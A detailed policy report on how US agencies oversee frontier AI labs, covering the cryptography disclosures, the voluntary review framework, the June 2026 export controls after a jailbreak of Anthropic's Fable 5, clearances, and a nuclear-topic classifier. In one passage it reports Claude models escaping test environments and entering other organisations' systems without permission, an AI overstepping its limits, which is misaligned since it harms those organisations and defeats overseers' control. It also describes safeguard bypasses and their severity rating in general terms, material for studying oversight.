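In the cryptography case, the first private talks took place in the summer, months before any public warning. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are not publishing their "exact discovery timelines", according to the joint statement on Anthropic's website, so outsiders can't measure the delay.

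The press and public easily confused these weaknesses with Anthropic's separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic published that research on 30 November. It had first shared the work with the US government and outside cryptographers, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Cryptographers judged the research interesting but no threat to anything in use.

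The unpublished weaknesses concern some of the older cryptography that protects systems today. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or explained whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

On 2 December the NSA published a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", an assessment they had reached "in consultation with these technology companies". They must have had a fairly detailed description of the attacks to make that assessment. It is not publicly known whether the NSA reproduced the attacks or tested the models that found them.

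#### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the newspaper's sources said the request was made in the weeks before the report. VandeHei separately reported that the administration had made a request during talks that had been going on since the summer. The accounts are compatible if the request came late in those talks.

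The NSA responded on 8 December that it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow this research, as *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) pointed out the same day. A pause in one branch of mathematics need not slow AI in general, so the NSA's response doesn't settle the main claim.

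Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention any request in their statement of 5 December. They defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. These measures would address part of the concern VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials, who feared that China could steal the work.

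#### What the public heard

The NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. It urged the owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its guidance, it also told operators to find and remove several older methods, some of them common on websites and in software signing. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that anyone has broken these methods, and that the government approves none of them for its national security systems.

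The companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", but confusion followed. Rumours spread that AI had nearly solved P versus NP, a famous problem with large implications for encryption, and cryptocurrencies plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as an attempt to calm people down. "Bank accounts are not being drained," a US official said.

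Partial secrecy also led people to guess at what was being withheld. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the methods the NSA had flagged that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind of encryption. If Valsorda is right, the guidance gave attackers a useful hint while leaving most operators of the affected systems unsure what to replace.

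The case for telling the government first is still strong, because a published attack could help criminals and foreign spies before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic has published freely when that danger was absent. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that affected no system in use, one on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and one on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

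Soghoian worries mainly that the recipient, the NSA, could have a reason to keep a weakness secret, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it already knew about these weaknesses, he argues, the country could have avoided a rushed and expensive migration. He has no evidence that it did, and says only people with access to classified information could tell. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the underlying mathematics.

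The December warning counts somewhat against this suspicion. An agency that hoped to exploit the weaknesses quietly would gain little by telling people to replace the cryptography. But at least two companies knew about the weaknesses by then, and the NSA could not expect them to stay secret.

### How the voluntary framework works

An earlier draft of Trump's order of 2 June 2026 allowed the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump worried that the draft would hold back American companies in competition with China, and the final version allows up to 30, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

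The procedure, as far as outsiders know it, runs like this:

1. Agencies led by the NSA develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of a model's cyber abilities. They had until 1 August to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.
2. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". He first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains.
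3. A developer asks whether its model is covered. Officials share the secret threshold only "as appropriate", according to The Next Web.
4. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The order attaches conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes.
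5. During those days the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported these handling rules from sources who knew about the White House meetings.
6. Officials from several offices review the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the finished document at the White House on 4 August, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

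The definition of a covered model is surprisingly loose, given that it depends on a classified benchmark. Axios' sources described a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but said the framework doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. Another source in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* described the government's approach as "you know what I mean". That source may not have seen the classified threshold, but any developer that hasn't seen it must judge for itself when to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic can guess that their newest model qualifies, but a company slightly behind them could guess wrong in good faith.

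Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A public benchmark would let developers train their models to score well, or to score badly on purpose, and might reveal which attacks worry the NSA. The government could still publish the general criteria and keep the test questions secret.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. An early look might matter most for these models, since a developer can't recall one once thousands of people have copies.

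Review by several offices draws on a wider range of expertise. The NSA knows about codebreaking, while CISA knows which hospitals and utilities would have to cope with an attack. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team the top models, meaning to attack them in search of weaknesses. That is hard to reconcile with CAISI's record of more than 40 evaluations, although the NSA may well be the only agency that can judge a new attack on encryption. The drawback of having several reviewers is that a developer may not know whose answer counts. Axios' sources said that even after the August meeting, companies were unsure how to approach the government and who would review their models.

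Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. Developers keep training a model and changing its safeguards until late in development, so test results from an early version may not apply to the one customers get. But a late test leaves less time to fix any problems, and by then the company may have announced a release date and promised the product to customers.

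Public information so far does not establish what happens if reviewers find something alarming. The order rules out using the framework as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the government can ask for a delay and the company can refuse. The Next Web still calls the arrangement a "de facto gating mechanism". The experience with GPT-5.6 supports that description, at least for companies that want good relations with the administration.

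### Models that stay inside the lab

A lab can use a model for months before releasing it, and may never release it. OpenAI's model had produced the geometry result by May, and Altman was still seeking approval at the end of July. A 30-day review at the end of such a period would miss most of the time the company's staff had been using the model.

Models can be dangerous in those months. The Hugging Face break-in happened before release. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. Unreleased models also found the cryptographic weaknesses, and anyone who stole those findings could have used them before the models were released.

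Early disclosure depends on the lab choosing to speak. Under the framework, a developer may ask about a model still under development, and in the cryptography case, labs reported a discovery with no release in view. But the officials' request for near-final models encourages labs to wait, and a lab that means to keep a model for its own research has no release date from which to count back 30 days.

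Rules on reporting incidents would help with part of this, though the reports would come after the harm. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Axios reported that US state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face, and that Congress has not defined what counts as an incident or who should investigate one.

The government could instead ask for access when a model first passes the cyber benchmark, whether or not the developer plans to sell it. The order already defines covered models by their ability, so this would mostly change when the government asks for access. Reviewers would have to look at more models, including many that labs later abandon, and some of their results would be out of date by release. Reviewers would also depend on the lab to run an early test honestly and report the score, unless government testers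 were already working with the model.

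## How private calls led to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, and the company shut both off for every customer. Both were available again on 1 July. The immediate trigger for the controls was a remark that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made on a phone call about another subject.

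The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that appeared to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that want to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting round such safeguards.

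### Distrust before the release

Some officials had lost trust in Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get the earlier Mythos model. The administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* says these organisations already had access when officials learned of them.

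Anthropic cut off the telecommunications company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without such a threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post's account makes Amazon's warning look less decisive, and Gizmodo points out that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper.

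The suspicion about China may also have influenced the June decision. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said it was part of the reason for the controls. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two sides discussed the jailbreak.

Anthropic had told officials Fable 5's release date several times and they had not objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company also says it had explicit approval to release the model. The US government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

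But officials had also made clear that this release would be the first test of Trump's new order on AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic seems to have thought the government's review was over, while officials were still watching how the company would behave.

### From Jassy's call to Lutnick's letter

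Soon after the release, Amazon's researchers found a way to partly bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy raised the finding with White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Bessent, and the two spoke that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs.

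The warning may have been less accidental than this account suggests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to Axios, at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

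The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, Lutnick used a restriction on foreigners to get a general withdrawal, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing of new models.

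It is unclear how thoroughly the government checked Amazon's finding before the letter went out. The official told Axios that the government ran its own tests after seeing that the issue needed attention, but gave no date. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, so any testing in that time must have been short. The NSA later judged Anthropic's repairs, but it is not publicly known whether the agency had reproduced the jailbreak before the letter was sent.

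Kessler also said that there was no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve these notices. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department had often used them for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale. The legal power to send them covers activities that may help to develop weapons of mass destruction. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

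### Where the accounts conflict

| Question | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could officials reach Amodei? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes | Fox Business |
| Did officials give warning? | They pleaded for hours before imposing controls | They had not mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline | Bracy; Herrera and Nolan |
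| Did Amodei refuse to act? | They asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused | The company never refused to fix anything | Nolan; Fox Business |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened up the stronger model's full hacking abilities | It gave access only to routine defensive work that other models can also do | Fox Business; Anthropic |

The dispute over the retreat matters least, because Amodei did speak to senior officials that day. Politico reported that Bessent told him directly he was making a bad decision.

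The accounts of the warning are harder to reconcile. If officials spent hours on Friday morning asking Anthropic to pull the model, the company can't have first heard of their concern at 1 p.m. Perhaps the earlier callers didn't describe it as a threat to national security. Phone records could settle the order of events, but neither side has published any. In any case, Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak from Amazon but not how seriously the government took it.

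Amodei's supposed refusal may have been partly a misunderstanding. He argued that the finding was narrow, and Anthropic kept the model online. The company could hardly have repaired the safeguards within 90 minutes, since the eventual repair took more than two weeks. An official who asked for a fix or a withdrawal and was told that neither was urgent could reasonably call that a refusal, while Anthropic could still honestly say it had been willing to work on a fix.

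The public evidence on severity favours Anthropic. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tried eight other models, some much weaker and one of them Chinese, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

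Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Its signatories argued that other leading models could do the same things, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Stamos also said that Amazon did not claim to have unlocked the ability to find every security flaw in a large system. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. Many of them probably hadn't seen Amazon's report, so the number of signatures is better evidence of professional opinion about the ban than of the strength of the finding itself.

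The administration's concern about Fable 5's abilities was a better argument than the jailbreak itself. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On this view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards mattered because a larger one might expose abilities that no other public model had. That was a reasonable worry, but Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of those abilities, and officials have published no evidence of one.

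### How the models came back

Officials at first gave different conditions for the models' return. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said that Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks.

Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts say no company knows how to build. By Thursday the two sides were reportedly working on a way to judge which jailbreaks were dangerous, a standard that a company could meet.

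Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had the technical knowledge to discuss the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists. He also spoke several times with Lutnick and with Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A US official told Axios that the company came wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and got it to make more.

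On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models four days later.

The fix was a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for withdrawing the model looks weaker, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

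Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure, according to Anthropic's own tests.

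Anthropic had commercial reasons to settle. It was preparing to go public, and investors would worry that the government could switch off its main product (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### The request to OpenAI

While the controls were still in force, two White House offices, Cairncross's and the science policy office, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

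OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got the first version, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on who chose them. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026), Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan describe a process in which OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback.

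OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". It accepted the limits as the fastest route to a wide release. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that the model would be generally available on 9 July.

When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." That accurately described Trump's order, but OpenAI had just seen its closest rival lose two products after declining a request from the same government. OpenAI may have agreed for other reasons too, such as wanting a say in the permanent review procedure, so its decision doesn't prove that it felt threatened.

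### A warning from an investor

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and a warning that could hurt the value of that investment was more credible than the same warning from a competitor. Amazon's researchers also provided an independent check, since Anthropic might have missed the flaw or decided that officials didn't need to hear about it.

Jassy's news reached Bessent without Anthropic's side of the story. To judge the danger, officials most needed to know whether other models could do the same thing. Anthropic told them on Friday that other models could, but by then it was defending a product the government wanted withdrawn, and the comparison sounded like an excuse. CAISI could have made the comparison itself if officials had sent it the finding and waited for the answer.

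Jassy had expressed concern about every leading lab, but his message narrowed as it passed through government, and officials acted only against Anthropic. They may have had good reasons, given what they believed about Mythos, but existing distrust of the company probably made the narrower reading easier to accept.

A less scrupulous company could use private calls to officials to damage a rival. There is no public evidence that any of the five other callers did so, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing who they were.

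### Requests backed by the power to punish

Amodei had to explain the jailbreak to the people who could shut his product down. In such a conversation, a company can't easily tell a question from a demand. A person familiar with the episode told Axios that the lesson for the industry was that "companies will not screw with the White House."

In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls turned voluntary review into required oversight. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls the result an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. A company that loses out under such a regime has no published criteria to cite and no procedure for appeal.

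US law limits informal pressure of this kind. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's top financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pushed insurers and banks to drop it because of its support for gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. It held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them to punish or suppress speech the government dislikes. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's power over the company, what the official said, and how the company reacted.

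It is unclear how far this protects an AI lab. *Vullo* concerned political advocacy. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech, although some earlier decisions protected published computer code. A lab would also have to show that officials wanted to suppress its views and weren't simply worried about hacking. Sacks denied that the controls were related to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

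The request to OpenAI would be especially hard to challenge in court because officials are not known to have threatened the company, and it said it was cooperating voluntarily. The letter to Anthropic was a formal order, so a court would probably first consider whether export-control law allowed it. Either company would have had to sue officials whose goodwill it needed for its next release.

### Whether labs will say less

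Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the controls could discourage labs from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic's experience gives labs some reason for caution. The company had said at launch that no safeguards were perfect. After the jailbreak, an administration official treated that admission as evidence of recklessness, telling Axios that Anthropic had known this could happen "and chose to distribute it anyway".

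If a lab finds a flaw in its own model and reports it, officials will force it to withdraw the model with probability *r*. If it stays silent, an outsider will find and report the flaw with probability *q*, and officials will then force a withdrawal with probability *s*. A lab that cared only about keeping its model online would report the flaw if *r* were less than *q* × *s*. For example, if *q* were 30% and *s* were 90%, it would report the flaw only if it thought *r* was below 27%.

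Amazon's warning gave labs a reason to raise their estimate of *q*, which favours candour, but the government's reaction gave them a reason to raise *r* as well. Officials who want to hear about flaws early therefore need to treat a lab that reports its own flaw more gently than one whose flaw is exposed by outsiders. The June controls did not directly punish self-reporting, because Amazon was the one that told the government. The earlier dispute over the Mythos list comes closer to doing so, although officials could fairly complain that Anthropic had told them about the extra organisations only after giving those organisations access.

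One advantage of informal contact was speed. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington within two days, and the models were back after 19 days. A lawsuit or formal rule-making would probably have taken much longer. The recovery was quick in large part because specialists on both sides could test a proposed fix and say whether it worked. But the same contacts had also helped to cause the shutdown, and customers lost access over a flaw that many experts considered minor.

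Labs have not visibly stopped sharing information with officials since then. Anthropic promised to share more with the government, and that summer several labs privately told officials about the weaknesses in cryptography. But outsiders would have trouble spotting a lab that had decided not to report a flaw, so these examples can't show that Murphy was wrong.

Security experts also feared that labs would avoid trouble by removing abilities that defenders need. Code that shows how a flaw works can help an attacker, but security teams use it to understand and repair the flaw. Moussouris said that any fix for the Amazon finding would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's new classifier partly supports her claim, since it blocks more of programmers' routine debugging requests than before.

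## Lab employees with security clearances and work with national laboratories

Technical staff from Anthropic and the government ended the Fable 5 dispute by testing a fix together. Such cooperation is harder when some of what one side knows is classified. A nuclear weapons designer may recognize a dangerous chatbot answer that the people who trained the model miss, but may be barred from telling them why it is dangerous. The US gets around this partly by giving some AI lab employees security clearances, and partly by having government scientists who already hold clearances work with the models.

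### How an employee gets a clearance

A researcher who wants a security clearance can't apply for one. The employer has to put the researcher forward, and only the government can grant, deny or revoke the clearance, according to DCSA's *FAQs*, guidance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees most contractors' clearances. The company itself needs approval first, so the whole procedure has several stages:

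1. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company because it needs to share secrets with it. Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for young companies, explains that a form in the contract documents sets out the level of clearance the work requires.
2. The government examines the company and decides whether to give it a facility clearance, which covers the organisation as a whole. At least three people there must hold personal clearances: the senior manager, the security officer and the official in charge of insider threats.
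3. The company nominates employees who need secret information for that contract.
4. Investigators look into each person's past, including foreign ties, debts and any criminal record, and the government decides whether to trust them.
5. The cleared employee sees only the secrets that the job requires, a condition known as need to know.

Cleared people also need an approved room and an approved computer system, since they can't discuss secrets over the office chat.

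DCSA rejects much of the paperwork the first time it is submitted. Its *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023) gave rejection rates of 53% for sponsorship packages and 70% for packages seeking a new or upgraded facility clearance. The latter went through 2.5 rounds on average. The agency wanted to cut both rates to about 15% and may have made progress since. A large lab can hire people who know the forms, but a small lab with no government customer can't start the process.

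A clearance generally lasts only while the person stays with the cleared employer and is likely to need access to classified information. If the government bars a company from classified work, its employees may therefore lose their access, even if the company still has something important to report.

Only US citizens can get an ordinary clearance. The government can give a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to some classified information, but not to top secret information or secret data on nuclear weapons design. This seriously restricts AI labs, which employ many foreign researchers. Just Security points out that some of these researchers work directly with unreleased models, and that a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber test could release controlled information to whoever runs it. A foreign researcher who runs a test properly could still see information that export law bars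 them from seeing.

### What a cleared employee can pass on

Officials can tell a cleared employee about a specific threat, such as which foreign group is trying to steal a model, or which step in making a weapon amateurs usually fail at. The employee can reply with technical detail and ask questions that only make sense to someone who knows the secret. But a clearance doesn't give the employee permission to hand over the company's own secrets. That permission still has to come from the employer or from laws that protect whistleblowers.

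A lab employee with a security clearance can't share classified information with an uncleared colleague of any rank, or with a cleared colleague who has no need to know it. This restriction continues after the job ends.

Suppose a lab's uncleared researchers test a model on nuclear questions and rate one answer as harmless textbook physics. A cleared colleague takes the transcript to a national laboratory, where a weapons scientist recognises a shortcut the government keeps secret. The colleague now knows the result matters, but she can't tell the researchers which sentence is the problem. If she asks them to block the whole topic, she may reveal roughly where the secret lies, and the model will refuse to help engineering students. If she says nothing, the harmless rating stands, and the lab may rely on it when it approves the next model.

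A lab employee with a security clearance needs officials to write an unclassified instruction specific enough for the lab's researchers to follow. Even then, the researchers can't tell whether they have fixed the real problem or only one wording of it, so someone with a clearance has to test the new version. The White House's review procedure uses a classified benchmark, so engineers similarly have to act on a result they can't see.

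Five Democratic senators asked in August 2026 for an unclassified explanation of how the government would judge AI models, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

### The Enduring Security Framework

The government had faced this problem with technology companies before. In 2009 the deputy heads of the Defense and Homeland Security departments and 18 American chief executives started the Enduring Security Framework, which dealt with security problems that no company or agency could solve alone. In emails to Google's Eric Schmidt and Sergey Brin, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, described how it worked. The agency later released the emails (Schmidt and Alexander, 2013).

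Over about 18 months, a group that included Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft secured the BIOS, the low-level software that starts a computer, against one threat. Google, Apple and Microsoft then took the lead on mobile devices and agreed on a set of security principles. Alexander explained that after companies and officials had done this initial work on a problem, the organisers held a classified briefing where they told chief executives about the specific threats and asked them to commit their companies to going ahead.

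The four-hour briefing on mobile devices was scheduled for 8 August 2012 in a secure building near San Jose airport. Alexander told Schmidt that Google's part in refining and deploying the solutions would be "essential". Schmidt replied that he would be on the East Coast that week. Brin had attended earlier sessions. Efrati's *When Silicon Valley Met the NSA* describes similar visits to NSA headquarters, where executives from Google, Microsoft and Intel regularly received top secret intelligence.

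This sequence handled the secrecy fairly well. By the time the executives heard the secret details, the companies had agreed on principles, and the executives mainly had to approve the work. Most of the engineers could presumably follow the principles without seeing the intelligence behind them.

The lawyer Jennifer Granick was less comfortable with it. She says in *Emails Reveal Close Google Relationship with NSA*, TRANSCEND Media Service's copy of an Al Jazeera America report, that the emails showed "informal information sharing" in a "vacuum", because the country had no established, transparent way to get security information to the right people.

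The precedent fits AI imperfectly because officials came to the technology companies with a threat they already understood. With a new AI model, neither side may yet know what to look for.

### Cleared staff and reserve officers

In January 2025, OpenAI promised that its researchers with security clearances would advise the national laboratories on AI safety in their nuclear security work (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). In February 2026, it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), cleared engineers help the government use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

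OpenAI didn't give numbers or explain what "in the loop" means. The researchers might review every troubling use of a model or only read an occasional report. The company keeps control of its safety systems under the agreement, so its cleared staff can probably see at least some of what those systems block.

The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. These employees therefore don't give OpenAI a regular route to the NSA, the agency best placed to judge a new attack on encryption. The Pentagon planned a separate working group of its own staff and leaders from the labs and cloud companies, where OpenAI expected to discuss new AI capabilities.

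In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a new part-time unit of the Army Reserve. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) names them as Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab who had led research at OpenAI; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; and Shyam Sankar of the data-analysis company Palantir. Three more joined in June 2026, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. By then the Army listed Weil as a former chief product officer.

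The Next Web reports that critics worry about conflicts of interest because the members' companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts. An executive who advises generals on what the Army needs could steer them towards what his company sells without mentioning a contract. Computer Weekly raised the same concern when the first four members joined.

The Army replied that the advice would be general. Its spokesman, Colonel Dave Butler, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the executives would help with "broader conceptual things like talent management", including how to recruit and train people with technical skills. But in the unit's first year, members' work also influenced the analysis of munitions supply data and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*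 (2026). Those subjects are much closer than talent management to what defence technology companies sell.

A better argument for the unit is that the Army wants people with current knowledge, which would soon go out of date if they had to leave industry to serve. The argument is persuasive if the officers stay out of decisions that affect their employers. None of the work the Army has described involves telling officials about unreleased models.

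### Anthropic and the nuclear tests

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information from the model in a top secret environment, where they could judge the answers using secrets that Anthropic didn't know. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such a setting. An extension to February 2025 let the NNSA test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well.

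After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive. The engineers could then look for these signs without knowing every reason behind them, which is what the cleared employee in the earlier example needed.

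Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as harmful or benign. The NNSA had secrets to protect and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

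Anthropic reports that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every mistake was a harmful prompt it missed. These misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). Harmful requests are far rarer among real users, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier performs in live use.

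The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations has about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 80. Such a classifier would raise almost 40,000 false alarms across a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

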